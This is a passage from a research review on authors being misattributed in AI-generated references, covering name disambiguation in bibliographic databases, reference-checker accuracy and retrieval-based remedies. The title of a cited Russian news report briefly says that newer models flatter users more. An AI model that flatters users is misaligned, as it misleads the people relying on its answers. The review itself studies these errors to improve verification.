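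Initials cause a similar loss of information in older papers. *Has Large-Scale Named-Entity Network Analysis Been Resting on a Flawed Assumption?* reports, citing Torvik and Smalheiser, that MEDLINE, the core of PubMed, first included full given names in 2002. Before 2014, PubMed listed affiliations only for first authors, according to *Building a PubMed knowledge graph*. A co-author of a 1995 paper may therefore appear only as "Lee J", with no affiliation.

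Researchers who change fields are also hard to identify, because their new work shares few topics, colleagues or references with the old. When She and colleagues tested the program, it missed about a fifth of the pairs that belonged together. They expect these misses to affect mainly early-career researchers, who have few co-authors to compare, and established researchers who have moved to another field.

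A program can try to prevent absurd merges by refusing to group papers whose authors' first names conflict, but this rule will harm people who change their names. Subramanian and colleagues, for example, stopped their program from grouping a John with a James, and they acknowledge that this will sometimes split one person's work.

Even in the most favourable test, error rates differ between ethnic groups. Lerchenmueller and Sorenson used census data to infer scientists' ethnicity from their surnames. Author-ity wrongly separated 0.95% of articles from the rest of the person's work when the surname was typically Asian, and 0.33% when it was typically white. Both rates are low, but the first is almost three times the second. All of these scientists worked with US grants, and the gap may be larger where more researchers share a surname.

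### Profiles in OpenAlex and Clarivate

Many studies of generated references use OpenAlex as their record of who wrote what. Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, compared OpenAlex's author IDs with those of Clarivate, the company behind Web of Science. They sampled 900 scholars each from China, the United States and Europe, all corresponding authors in highly ranked journals between 2019 and 2023. They used a language model with web search to help decide which papers belonged to whom.

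| Scholars out of 900 | China | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Clarivate ID | 30 | 14 | 9 |
| Several Clarivate IDs | 147 | 104 | 112 |
| No OpenAlex ID | 72 | 108 | Not stated |
| Several OpenAlex IDs | 87 | 54 | Not stated |

Clarivate had split the work of about 16% of the Chinese scholars and 12% of the Americans across multiple IDs. In the Chinese sample, 40 IDs each combined the work of more than one person, compared with five in the American sample. Zhao and Chen report 171 such IDs for Europe. They do not explain this surprisingly high number, which may be a mistake.

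They found that Clarivate's recall was generally higher than its precision, and concluded that it merges people more often than it misses papers. However, they pooled the papers from all of a scholar's IDs before calculating recall, so someone whose work Clarivate had split between three profiles could still have a recall of 100%, even though a user who opened one profile would see only part of that work. They described OpenAlex's precision as "not high" in any region. Its recall exceeded 90% in information science and electronics and was much lower in mathematics, physics and the life sciences.

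The sampling makes comparisons between regions uncertain. Zhao and Chen first removed every name linked to more than three email addresses, which would exclude the most common names. They then took as many scholars as they could from the harder remaining cases, and China had about twice as many of those as the United States or Europe. The Chinese results may look worse partly because the sample was harder. Including the most common names might also have made the results worse for every region.

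OpenAlex has since split about 3.2 million profiles that wrongly combined several people, according to its *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026). Some of the remaining profiles combined people with completely different names because the program had given other clues more weight than the name. OpenAlex planned to fix those next. A test that compares a model's answers with OpenAlex profiles can therefore count a correct answer as wrong or a wrong answer as correct, and the result may change after an update.

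### What ORCID solves and what it leaves open

If every author had an ORCID iD and every paper listed it, most of this work would be unnecessary. Even partial coverage helps. OpenAlex used conflicting ORCID iDs to find its 3.2 million mixed profiles.

The main gap in ORCID is coverage. An ORCID iD is present "far less often than people assume", according to OpenAlex's *Disambiguation*, and publishers do not add it to older papers after an author registers. Senior and inactive researchers are reportedly less likely to have one, and uptake varies by discipline. Subramanian and colleagues report that authors had claimed only about 13% of the publication records on INSPIRE, a physics database that lets them claim their work.

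Researchers fill in much of their ORCID record themselves, so it can contain errors. In *recent bugs in name disambiguation*, Jason Priem (2024), who runs OpenAlex, told users that linking 56 million more authorships to ORCID iDs had brought typing errors and false claims into the database. An ORCID record also doesn't show which name in a paper's author list belongs to the researcher. If Wei Wang claims a paper by W. Wang and Wen Wang, a program still has to work out which of those names is Wei Wang's.

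OpenAlex now estimates that ORCID data are right about 95% of the time. The errors did disproportionate damage because earlier versions of its program treated all ORCID data as correct. If an author's profile contains someone else's ORCID iD, the program may treat that other person's papers, colleagues and subjects as evidence about the author. OpenAlex has responded by keeping ORCID data more separate from its other evidence.

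In the user report *Significant errors in author information*, Jason Augustyn (2026) describes a case that combined several such errors. OpenAlex's downloadable data credited a paper by Miaosen Pang to "Marion Pang". The website had the right name, but Pang's profile seemed to include the work of another biomedical researcher, and its ORCID iD did not match Pang. This single case does not show how common the problem is.

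Testing a disambiguation program only on authors registered with ORCID may make it look more accurate than it is, because people who keep their ORCID records up to date are probably easier to identify than those who don't.

### Citations, graphs and language models

Newer programs combine more kinds of evidence. LEAD, a system by Tuccari and colleagues, matches Italian academics in a government register to their profiles in Scopus, a commercial database. One of its test cases is Davide Rossi, an associate professor of electronic engineering at the University of Bologna. Scopus has two profiles under that name in Bologna, one for him and one for an associate professor of computer science at the same university.

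Name, city, employer and rank all match, so LEAD compares the papers each Rossi cites. It calculates the share of a profile's references that also appear in papers by other Italian academics in electronic engineering. The overlap was 92.2% for the engineer and 5.7% for the computer scientist. If the overlap is below 15%, LEAD uses a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to judge the case from the papers' titles and keywords, the citation overlap and the co-authors' subjects.

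| Method on 606 difficult cases | Precision | Recall | F1 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation overlap alone | 96.6% | 92.9% | 94.7% | 2 seconds |
| Language model alone | 97.7% | 89.8% | 93.6% | 90 minutes |
| LEAD | 96.2% | 97.2% | 96.7% | 31 minutes |

The language model helped most where there was little to compare. One academic had two Scopus profiles, one with 14 papers and the other with one. Citation overlap was below 4% for both, so the citation test rejected them, but the model correctly accepted both. The overall gain is modest, about 15 more correct decisions out of 606. Tuccari and colleagues also chose the 15% threshold using the same cases they used for the final scores. The method needs an official record of each person's field, which Italy keeps but many countries may not.

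*GRAND-HC* (Sun, Jin and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem in the worked example, where a less published author's work is attributed to a prolific author with the same name. For nearly 40% of the shared names in two large test sets, one person had written more than half the papers. A program trained on such data learns mostly from prolific authors' papers and learns less about how to separate the other authors. GRAND-HC gives more weight during training to pairs of papers that it has grouped wrongly. It represents papers as a network, with links for shared co-authors, institutions and venues, and uses those links again when it groups the papers.

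The program must also estimate how many people share a name. In the AMiner test set, an average of 62 people shared each name, but one common method estimated 27 and another 46. Underestimates like these make the program group different people's papers together. GRAND-HC's estimates were close enough that its F1 hardly changed when Sun and colleagues stopped supplying the true number. It scored 84.9% on the AMiner set and 84.2% on an early version of WhoIsWho.

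Sun and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B, a small language model, which scored 70.1% and 63.2%. They used it only to measure how similar the titles, abstracts and venues were, without asking it to reason about the authors or giving it co-author links. The comparison therefore shows how much is lost by relying on text alone, but not how a larger model would do with all the evidence.

Another limitation is that Sun and colleagues report pairwise scores. If one person wrote most of the papers under a name, most of the pairs also come from that person's papers, so F1 could rise even if the method does no better on the less published authors it is meant to help.

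### What a single reference leaves to work with

A language model asked about "W. Wang" has the same problem as these databases, often with less information. The co-authors are usually the best clue in a reference to who the person is. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues ran their program on papers without author names, its F1 fell by 36.7 points for sorting papers from scratch and 15.6 points for assigning new ones. Removing affiliations or keywords lowered F1 by about 9 to 11 points on the first task and 4 to 6 points on the second.

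S2AND's score fell by only 1.7 points without co-author data, presumably because it could still use affiliations, topics and references. Someone trying to identify an author from a citation alone has less of this other information to use.

Generated references can falsify this evidence as well as omit it. In the biomedical test by Topaz and colleagues, models often gave false co-authors for real papers. If the false co-authors listed with one W. Wang happen to have worked with another W. Wang, a program could choose the wrong person. It is safer to identify the paper first by its title or DOI, then use the co-authors and affiliations in the publisher's record to help decide which Wang wrote it.

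## How reliably can generated references be checked automatically?

Automatic checkers are useful for flagging references that deserve a closer look, but on ordinary published papers most of their flags would be false alarms. The better ones detect incorrect author lists, but none of the published checkers seems to identify which person a name belongs to.

### How a checker reaches a verdict

A checker splits a reference into fields, searches for records of the cited work, compares the fields with those records and decides whether to flag the reference. A mistake at any step can make a real work look invented or leave a wrong author undetected.

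Splitting a reference into fields is hard because PDFs don't mark where a title ends and a venue begins. The program that Bienz and colleagues ran on conference papers treats everything between the last "references" or "bibliography" and the next "appendix" as the reference list, and it recognises 12 citation formats. A language model can handle more formats but may change the text while extracting it. In *CiteAnchor*, Tong, Nie and Zhang (2026) tell their model to fix obvious formatting problems while it extracts the fields. If the model also replaced a wrong author with the right one, the checker could not detect the error.

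The search can miss a real work because no database covers everything. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) built *HALLMARK*, a benchmark of 2,526 references for testing checkers, and found that language models handle such gaps badly. When they gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a lookup tool, the share of real references it wrongly flagged rose from 12.7% to 43.1%. Models with database access tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only if several databases have no match or a record contradicts it.

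Comparing authors is difficult too, because databases often hold incomplete author lists. CheckIfExist, a free web tool, searches Crossref first and turns to Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex if the match is weak or a field disagrees. Abbonato (2026), in *CheckIfExist*, gives the tool's score for a reference with a good title match and a poor author match as

$$\text{confidence} = S_{\text{title}} - 0.5\,(100 - S_{\text{author}}),$$

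where both similarities run from 0 to 100. A reference with a perfect title and half the real authors scores 75, and further penalties lower the score. This is much stricter about authors than the formula of Zhao, Tang and Qian, which can give a similar reference 0.90 and accept it.

This strictness can penalize correct references. $S_{\text{author}}$ is the share of the real authors whose surnames appear in the reference, so a correct "Smith et al." for a ten-author paper would score only 55, unless the program makes an exception. The published algorithm also lists authors as "potential fabricated authors" if any of the three databases omits them, so one incomplete record could flag a real author. Tong and colleagues' checker, CiteAnchor, is more cautious and treats an extra name as an error only when two independent records omit it.

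In the last step, the checker in *CiteAudit* gives each reference a single verdict, real or fake. To save time, it immediately accepts any reference whose similarity to an already verified one is above 0.92. A reference that copies a verified one but changes a co-author might therefore pass without a new comparison.

CiteAnchor makes two decisions: whether a reference is wrong, and whether its remaining details identify one real work. Fixed rules settled 80% of the references in its main test, and a language model judged the rest. When Tong and colleagues had the model judge everything at once from the same records, F1 fell from 84.1% to 64.3%. So a checker's accuracy depends heavily on how it weighs the evidence, even when the search has gone well.

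*BibAgent* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that mainly checks whether a source supports the claim that cites it. If the source is behind a paywall, the program compares the claim with what later papers say about that source. This is a sensible substitute, but later papers may have copied the same mistaken attribution. The program also labels a work a "ghost citation" when it finds neither a DOI nor a convincing match in a repository, so it could mislabel a real but poorly indexed book.

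### Accuracy in tests

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five free tools, including CheckIfExist, on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found problems in 33. This is the only independent test of CheckIfExist among the studies compared here. Abbonato presented the tool without measuring its accuracy on an outside set of false references, as *Hallucination Detector* (2026) points out.

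The table includes two of those tools. The rows for *CiteAudit*, CiteAnchor and GPTZero are based on the same 3,356 references from real manuscripts, 467 of which were wrong.

| Checker | Who ran the test | Faulty references caught | Correct references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CiteAudit* system | Its developers | 95.1% | 5.2% |
| *CiteAudit* system, using GPT-5.6 Luna | Tong and colleagues, who built a rival | 77.3% | 4.2% |
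| CiteAnchor, using GPT-5.6 Luna | Its developers | 80.9% | 1.9% |
| GPTZero | The *CiteAudit* team, who built a rival | 72.4% | 47.0% |
| CheckIfExist | Badalova and Mayr | 93.9% | 47.9% |
| HalluCiteChecker | Badalova and Mayr | 54.5% | 28.2% |

None of these figures comes from a vendor, although several come from researchers testing their own software. In a vendor report, *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions*, Esau, Shmatko and colleagues say that GPTZero's tool found more than 50 invented references after they set out to scan 300 papers. That count doesn't show how many false references the tool missed or how many real ones it flagged.

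*CiteAudit* reports a 47% false-alarm rate for GPTZero, but at ICLR the tool flagged only about 9,000 of more than 700,000 citations. Even if every flag had been wrong, the false-alarm rate would have been about 1.3%. The tool or its settings must have differed, or another filter must have removed most of the flags. The *CiteAudit* result is therefore a poor guide to how GPTZero performs when a conference uses it.

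Clean test data can also make a checker look better than it is. *CiteAudit* includes a second set of references, in which the real ones come from official BibTeX files and the false ones are deliberate alterations. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the 3,586 real references in that set, but it flagged 1,379 of the 2,889 real references from manuscripts, or 48%. *CiteAudit* argues that the two sets give similar results because GPTZero caught 72.4% of the false references in both. That suggests the false references are realistic, but GPT-5.2's results show that the real references in the two sets clearly differ.

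In *Detecting Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Model Outputs*, Misra and Udandarao (2026) report a smaller pilot with about 200 references from three models. Their program first looks for an exact match of title and first author, then for similar records, and finally uses a small language model to compare the best candidates. The first two steps found about 65% and 75% of the invented references. With the language model added, about 80% of the program's flags were right. About 16% of the references were invented, so these percentages rest on roughly 33 examples.

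A language model's accuracy as a reference checker can change even when the test stays the same. Kim and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 on the same references in May and September 2026, and its false-alarm rate rose from 7.2% to 15.4%. In a separate experiment, rewording the prompt changed models' false-alarm rates by 10 to 37 percentage points.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Invented references are rare in published papers, so even a good checker raises more false alarms than true ones. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, the audit of 111 million references, estimate that 0.27% of references in PubMed Central papers were invented by August 2025. Suppose that a checker catches 95% of invented references and wrongly flags only 1% of real ones. In 10,000 references, it would correctly flag about 26 of the 27 inventions and wrongly flag about 100 of the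 9,973 real works. The share of correct flags is

$$\frac{0.0027 \times 0.95}{0.0027 \times 0.95 + 0.9973 \times 0.01} \approx 0.20.$$

The same checker would do much better on SSRN, where Zhao and colleagues put the rate at 1.91%. About 65% of its flags would be right.

Most of the tested checkers have false-alarm rates well above 1%. If 0.27% of references are invented, the rates in the table imply that about 10% of CiteAnchor's flags would be right, compared with about 5% for the *CiteAudit* system and 0.5% for CheckIfExist. These estimates are rough because the tests also counted wrong authors as faults, while the 0.27% covers only made-up titles. Some of the remaining flags would point to real mistakes in a reference, but they would not be evidence that the cited work was invented.

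The 80% precision in Misra and Udandarao's pilot also depends on the high share of invented references. If their program caught 75% of the invented references, it must have wrongly flagged nearly 4% of the others. With the same error rates, its precision would be about 5% if only 0.27% of references were invented.

Bienz and colleagues' results are close to this calculation. Their program accepts only exact matches so that it misses as few errors as possible, which leaves 5 to 10 references per paper for a person to check. For their 353 papers from 2025, that would be about 1,800 to 3,500 references, of which 38 had titles that did not exist. Only 1% or 2% of the manual checks would have turned up an invented work, though some of the others revealed badly wrong author lists.

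The risk to an individual author is larger than a 1% error rate suggests, because a paper has many references. If false alarms were independent, an honest paper with 40 real references would have a

$$1 - 0.99^{40} \approx 0.33$$

chance of getting at least one. In practice, false alarms will cluster in papers that cite works the databases cover poorly. Zhao and colleagues mention niche venues, non-English journals and fields whose references omit titles. New papers are another problem. GPT-5.1, working from memory, wrongly flagged 41.1% of the real papers in Kim and colleagues' main test and 75.9% of those from 2024 and 2025.

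Running a second checker on the flagged references is less useful if it searches the same databases as the first, because both will miss any paper that those databases lack. If the second checker had the same error rates but made its mistakes independently, about 96% of the references flagged by both would be invented. A person can check other sources, such as the journal's table of contents or the cited pages themselves, as Bienz and colleagues did when a web search failed.

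### False flags and disputes

No published account seems to describe a conference or journal punishing an author because of a reference checker's mistake. The nearest evidence comes from ICLR, whose organisers, according to Kim and colleagues, found a significant false-positive rate when they screened references for the 2026 meeting. ICLR's retrospective on the meeting (2026) reports 19,525 valid submissions and 779 desk rejections (rejections for breaking the rules).

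*Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) presents another checker and draws test cases from 647 of these papers, all rejected for fabricated references. GPTZero had flagged about 1,000 manuscripts. If all 647 came from that group, people upheld the flags for roughly two-thirds of the manuscripts. Many authors withdrew their papers before a decision, so the other third were not necessarily false alarms.

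In its policy on machine-written papers, ICLR (2025) said that it would use AI-text detectors, a related kind of tool, to select papers for closer checking. It said that area chairs, who oversee the reviewing, would examine these papers before it took action, because the detectors can give false positives. The computational linguistics conference ACL also used an automated system, on the final versions of papers accepted for 2026, and reports finding more than 100 that cited non-existent works.

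Researchers who build tests for checkers also mistake real papers for hallucinated ones. In one part of *HALLMARK*, an audit of the answer key reclassified 27 references from hallucinated to real. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had flagged 19 of them as hallucinated, and the uncorrected key would have counted those errors as correct answers.

Some disputes would remain even with perfect records, because conferences have not agreed on what counts as a hallucinated citation. A citation that gives the wrong venue for a real paper is inaccurate, but its source is not invented. When Kim and colleagues counted flags on such references as false accusations, a different checker ranked first. They write that "a flag from any verifier is an accusation against a named author", and recommend that a flag start a human review rather than serve as a finding.

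### When the title matches and the authors don't

Many false references would pass a check that only looks for the title. Tong and colleagues studied 423 of the faulty references in *CiteAudit* and traced 252 to a single real work. In 185 of those, or 44% of the 423, only the authors were wrong. A title search would pass at least these misattributions.

Zhao and colleagues, whose audit matches titles, describe real titles with wrong details as a relatively minor problem. The 423 references come from a test collection, not a random sample of papers, so we can't tell from them how common such errors are in the literature. But they do show that the errors are common enough among known bad references to be worth counting separately.

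A checker can find the right paper and still accept a reference with the wrong authors. One reference to *ATOM3D*, a real paper on machine learning for molecules, lists ten authors, seven of whom are not among the paper's 13. The *CiteAudit* system accepted the reference, attributing the mismatch to truncated or differing records. GPT-5.6 Luna with web search also accepted it and wrongly stated that the author list matched. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the two hardest errors for almost every model to detect were swapped authors and titles that differed from the real one by a word or two.

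Checking only the title and first author misses one of the most common kinds of misattribution. Topaz and colleagues found that language models often get both right but invent the co-authors. Misra and Udandarao's program can accept a reference once the title and first author match, so it can miss these errors.

Even a complete match of names does not establish which person each name refers to. A checker could correctly accept "W. Wang" and then link the name to a different W. Wang's profile. To avoid that, it would also need author name disambiguation.

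### When an invented work looks confirmed

Each citation of an invented work makes it a little easier to find false evidence that the work exists. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists. Zhao and colleagues found that such entries with no traceable publication have multiplied since 2024 in all four archives they studied.

When a title was missing from the other databases, they accepted it as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it. This is a reasonable way to avoid rejecting old books and obscure reports, but it will also accept an invented title that several papers have copied. Their count of invented references is therefore likely to miss the most widely copied ones.

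CiteAnchor instead ignores entries that come only from reference lists. It correctly rejected "A survey on efficient deployment of large language models", credited to Chen Zhu and others, which three other methods accepted. *CiteAudit* had found a web page that repeated the reference and counted it as confirmation. But some real works also appear online only in other people's references, and CiteAnchor may flag those. Searching for the work itself in a library catalogue or the journal issue could distinguish these works from fabricated ones.

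For similar reasons, a valid identifier is weak evidence that a reference is correct. The preprint number in the Chen Zhu reference is valid, but it leads to a paper by other people on a different subject. Of the 171 faulty references that Tong and colleagues could not trace to a real source, 39 gave an arXiv number. Thirty-five of those numbers were valid, but none led to a paper with the cited title. A checker must therefore compare the record behind the identifier with the rest of the reference. In Kim and colleagues' test, a program that checked only whether the DOI worked caught 21.8% of the false references.

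A DOI also proves only that someone registered an object. The ghost-authored records on Zenodo have working DOIs, and a checker that compared their titles and authors with the registered details would find an exact match, because the uploader supplied both.

### What a test of misattribution would need

Existing benchmarks test whether checkers can spot bad references, which is only part of the problem. The design below is an inference from entity-resolution research, and no standards body or research group seems to have adopted it.

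The test would separately score whether the work exists, whether the author list is right, and whether the model or checker identifies the right people. A single score would let success at the first task hide failure at the others. The test would accept every legitimate version of a work. To test identity, it would include groups of researchers who share a name, with publication lists that people had checked by hand. The model would have to give enough detail about who wrote the paper, such as an employer or another publication, to distinguish that person from others with the same name.

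Evaluators would need to break down results by how common the name is and how prominent the researcher is, since both probably affect the errors. They should report average accuracy over people as well as papers. If one W. Wang wrote 90 papers and another wrote 10, a model that credits all 100 to the first is 90% accurate over papers but 50% accurate over people.

| Requirement | Studies that meet it, at least in part |
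|---|---|
| Separate scores for existence and author list | Topaz and colleagues; Bienz and colleagues; Kim and colleagues |
| A score for personal identity | Apparently none for generated references |
| Acceptance of all legitimate versions | Rao and Callison-Burch; Tong and colleagues |
| Results by prominence of the work or author | Rao and Callison-Burch; Niimi; Kalhor and Mashhadi |
| Results by how common the name is | Apparently none for generated references |
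| Averages over people | Apparently none for generated references |
| Agreement between human annotators | Tong and colleagues |

The audit by Zhao and colleagues partly addresses which person a name refers to. To decide which real researchers receive credit from invented references, they linked a name to a profile only if the citing paper was close in content to that person's earlier work. This does little to distinguish namesakes in the same field, and they did not score whether each link was correct.

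Human agreement matters because the people who write the answer key may disagree about hard cases. Misra and Udandarao mention that they measured it but give no figure. Tong and colleagues had two people decide independently whether each of the 423 references pointed to one real work, and they agreed on 415. Cohen's kappa corrects this for the agreement $p_e$ that chance alone would produce, here about 0.52:

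$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.981 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} \approx 0.96.$$

The reported kappa is very high, but it counts as agreements another 31 references that the second annotator marked as ambiguous. Counting them as disagreements would lower kappa to about 0.81. Annotators would probably agree less often on which W. Wang wrote a paper, so a test of author identity should report agreement on that question separately and allow "cannot tell" as an answer.

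## What reduces misattribution when a model writes references?

The most effective remedy tested so far is to have the model find the paper and a program copy the reference details from a bibliographic database. This prevents wrong and missing author names as long as the model has chosen the right paper. Changing the prompt, adding web search and letting the model leave gaps all have smaller or less certain effects. None of these remedies identifies which of several researchers who share a name, such as W. Wang, wrote a paper.

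Using a newer model may be the simplest way to avoid references to works that don't exist. Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news report from November 2026, describes a Stanford study that reran the prompts from well-known papers on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. The study found that the newest models hardly ever invented references. But a model can still list the wrong authors for a real title, so misattributions may not be as rare as invented references.

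### Prompts that make matters worse

Zhao, Tang and Qian tested how instructions affect the references that models write from memory. They gave four models 144 research questions from six broad fields, using five versions of the prompt. The basic version asked for a paragraph with five references. The second restricted the references to a range of years, typically five years ending in 2025. The third asked for a short literature survey with eight references, and the fourth told the model not to claim access to memorised training documents. The fifth combined these three demands. The table gives the percentage of references that a program matched to a real work.

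| Prompt | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 38.1 | 23.5 | 9.0 | 6.8 |
| Range of years | 11.9 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Survey | 47.5 | 20.3 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| No claims of memorised documents | 34.9 | 17.5 | 7.8 | 4.5 |
| All three | 10.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Of the three separate demands, the range of years did the most harm. Fewer than 3% of the models' references fell outside the range, but few of the references were real. It is more likely that the models had learned few recent papers than that they put new dates on real older ones. A reference that is perfect except for a badly wrong year scores exactly 0.85, the pass mark, so one more error would leave it unresolved. If redating were the main problem, the unresolved share should therefore have risen most, but Claude Sonnet's rose by only seven points, while its fabricated share rose by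 19.

Asking for a survey raised Claude Sonnet's rate by nine points, whereas the two small open models did worse. A survey can cite well-known papers, and Claude may have known enough of them to fill one. The fourth prompt made little difference to any model.

Zhao, Tang and Qian chose these prompts to imitate what people ordinarily ask of writing tools, so their results show which requests to avoid, especially asking for recent papers without search. Because they always asked for an exact number of references, they could not learn whether a model does better when it may return fewer. Author names also count for only a fifth of their score, so the table is a poor guide to whether the right people received credit.

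Newer systems seem to respond similarly to citation requirements. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, checked 36 academic-style documents from Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Stricter citation requirements were associated with more invalid or inconsistent references. Prompts without such requirements more often led to unsupported conceptual claims.

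Unlike an unsupported claim, which credits nobody, a false reference can credit the wrong person. The study averaged nine documents per system, so it can suggest the direction of the effect but not its size. Its results fit Naboulsi's finding that fabrication rose sharply when a prompt asked for at least two citations.

### What search fixes

Search lets a model cite papers it never learned about or remembers only partly. Rao and Callison-Burch describe a 2024 comparison in which Aljamaan and colleagues scored six systems on errors across seven fields of a reference. Chatbots that relied on memory got the worst possible score, while tools that retrieve papers, such as Elicit and SciSpace, made almost no errors.

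General-purpose models with web search are much less reliable, and reading more pages doesn't seem to solve the problem. In Rao and Callison-Burch's own test, GPT-5 consulted a median of 50 sources for each reference and got 81.4% of fields right, while Gemini 3 Flash consulted eight and got 88.9% right.

Rao and Callison-Burch think models often find the right paper but rebuild the reference from memory instead of copying it. This is plausible, but they could not observe it because the companies' search tools don't show whether a detail came from a web page or the model's weights.

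In *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, Szeider (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 find papers through web search, and the model changed an author's name from Ma'mon Abu Hammad to Manal Abu Hammad. Szeider explains such errors as the model "correcting" unfamiliar names to more common ones. This could misdirect credit, because readers would think the author was someone else, and a search for the new name might find a real person.

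### Copying the record

In July 2026, the journal *PNAS* retracted a commentary on lymphoid structures in the ageing brain. According to *谁的锅？*, a Chinese news report by 李 and 梅 (2026), the authors had used Microsoft Copilot to turn their sources' PubMed numbers into formatted references and had not checked the results. Most of the dozen or so references matched nothing in public databases. The journal also objected to a figure made with AI.

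Each PubMed number identifies a single record, so an ordinary reference manager could have fetched the details without a language model. Copilot presumably wrote plausible references without looking up the numbers. If the numbers were right, the authors had already identified the papers to cite, and the people who wrote those papers lost credit when Copilot formatted the references.

Szeider built a tool, MCP-DBLP, that exports bibliography entries without having the model write them. A researcher can write a rough note such as "Devlin paper from 2018", and the model searches DBLP, the computer science index, and picks a record. The model immediately passes that record's key to a program, so that the model doesn't have to reproduce the key later. The program downloads the entry from DBLP and changes only the label that the manuscript uses to cite it. At the end, the program writes all the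 entries to a file and returns only the file's location, so the model has no chance to alter an author's name in the exported entries.

For the test, Szeider described 104 papers in vague terms, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025", and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 find them in three separate runs. One version used only web search, another searched DBLP but had the model write the entry, and the third copied the entry directly from DBLP. The table gives average percentages.

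| Result | Web search only | DBLP, model writes | DBLP, program copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 28.2 | 47.1 | 82.7 |
| Right paper, details missing | 11.9 | 36.5 | 0 |
| Right paper, author list cut short | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Right paper, wrong details | 6.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong paper | 18.6 | 15.1 | 15.7 |
| Nothing found | 30.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

Most of the improvement in author information came from letting the model search DBLP, which eliminated wrong details and shortened author lists even when the model wrote the entry itself. Copying entries directly from DBLP mainly restored missing DOIs, volumes and page numbers. It also restored first names that the model had abbreviated, which matters when several people share a surname and initial.

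Szeider took the correct answers from DBLP too, so a copied entry for the right paper was bound to match. The zeros in the last column therefore show that the program copies faithfully, but the test can't detect errors in DBLP's own records.

Direct copying also cannot help when the model chooses the wrong paper. The program then produces an accurate reference to someone else's work, and checking it against DBLP will reveal no error. These references made up about nine-tenths of the failures that remained with copying.

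Szeider attributes the wrong-paper errors to vague descriptions, because the share of these errors was similar in all three versions. "Chaki ieee25", for example, could match several DBLP records. But web search returned nothing for almost a third of the papers, so it had fewer chances to choose a wrong one. Among the references each version supplied, 27% were for the wrong paper with web search and 16% with direct copying, so the database probably also helped the model identify the right paper. Szeider expects better results when the model can ask the user which Chaki paper they mean, which the test did not allow.

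### Drafting first and correcting afterwards

Rao and Callison-Burch's tool, clibib, accepts a DOI, another identifier, a web address or a title. It gets records from the Zotero Translation Server, open software that collects them from Crossref, DBLP, PubMed and other sources. In the more successful of two designs, it corrects a reference in four steps:

1. The model searches the web and drafts the reference.
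2. A program looks up the paper by its web address, its DOI or, failing those, its title. If the Zotero server finds nothing, the program tries Crossref directly.
3. The program compares the title of the record with the title of the paper and discards the record if they are too different.
4. The model receives the draft and the record, without any search tools. It replaces the draft's details with those in the record and keeps its own only where the record has a gap. If the titles seem to belong to different papers, it leaves the draft alone.

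For the third step, the program uses Jaccard similarity, the number of words that two titles share divided by the number of different words in both:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} \ge 0.3.$$

A title check that accepts a word-overlap score of 0.5 can match the wrong paper. "Generative adversarial nets" and "Generative adversarial networks" are separate publications, but they share two of their four distinct words, so they score 0.5 and pass. Looking up the paper by DOI avoids most of this risk, because a DOI normally leads to one record.

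On the 931-paper benchmark, this raised the share of correct fields from 83.6% to 91.5% and the share of fully correct references from 50.9% to 78.3%. Rao and Callison-Burch also tried a one-stage design, in which the model searches the web, selects what to look up in clibib and writes the reference in one process. They could not test Gemini in this design because Google's interface did not allow its search tool and clibib in the same request.

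| Model | Fields correct in draft | One stage | Two stages | Correct fields spoiled, one stage | Correct fields spoiled, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.4% | 86.7% | 92.5% | 4.3% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.2% | 5.3% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.9% | Not tested | 94.9% | Not tested | 1.0% |

The overall rate of new errors was 4.8% with one stage and 0.8% with two. The first figure covers two models and the second covers three, but GPT-5 and Claude each show the same large drop individually. The drop matters because new errors offset corrections. In the one-stage test, the models corrected 1,277 fields and introduced errors into 592, which offset nearly half the gain. The overall rates for two stages imply about 1,980 corrections and 155 new errors, which offset about 8% of the gain.

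Rao and Callison-Burch attribute the improvement to the simpler task. In the one-stage design, the model has to search, choose a paper, interpret the result and write the reference. In the second stage of the two-stage design, it only has to compare two entries.

That explanation makes sense, but the comparison can't separate it from another difference between the designs. In the two-stage design, the program seems to have taken the web address or DOI from the benchmark's own data about the paper, while in the one-stage design the model had to find the identifier itself and could look up the wrong paper. A fairer test would give both designs the same identifier. In ordinary use, someone who has only a title and a first author would probably gain less than the two-stage figures suggest.

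Rao and Callison-Burch's results for recent papers suggest that gaps in the databases are not the main remaining obstacle, at least for the one-stage design, although they regard them as such. In that design, clibib returned a record for 85.3% of lookups for recent papers, but the share of correct fields rose only from 55.8% to 60.4%. In many cases the model must have looked up the wrong paper or failed to use the record it received.

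The correct answers and the corrections also came partly from the same Zotero server, which could exaggerate the gains. Rao and Callison-Burch checked this by looking separately at fields where they had compared the answers with DBLP or PubMed, and found larger gains there than overall. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because DBLP contained only 22 of the 250 quantum computing papers they looked up, so most answers in that field had no second source.

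### Did copying fix the authors?

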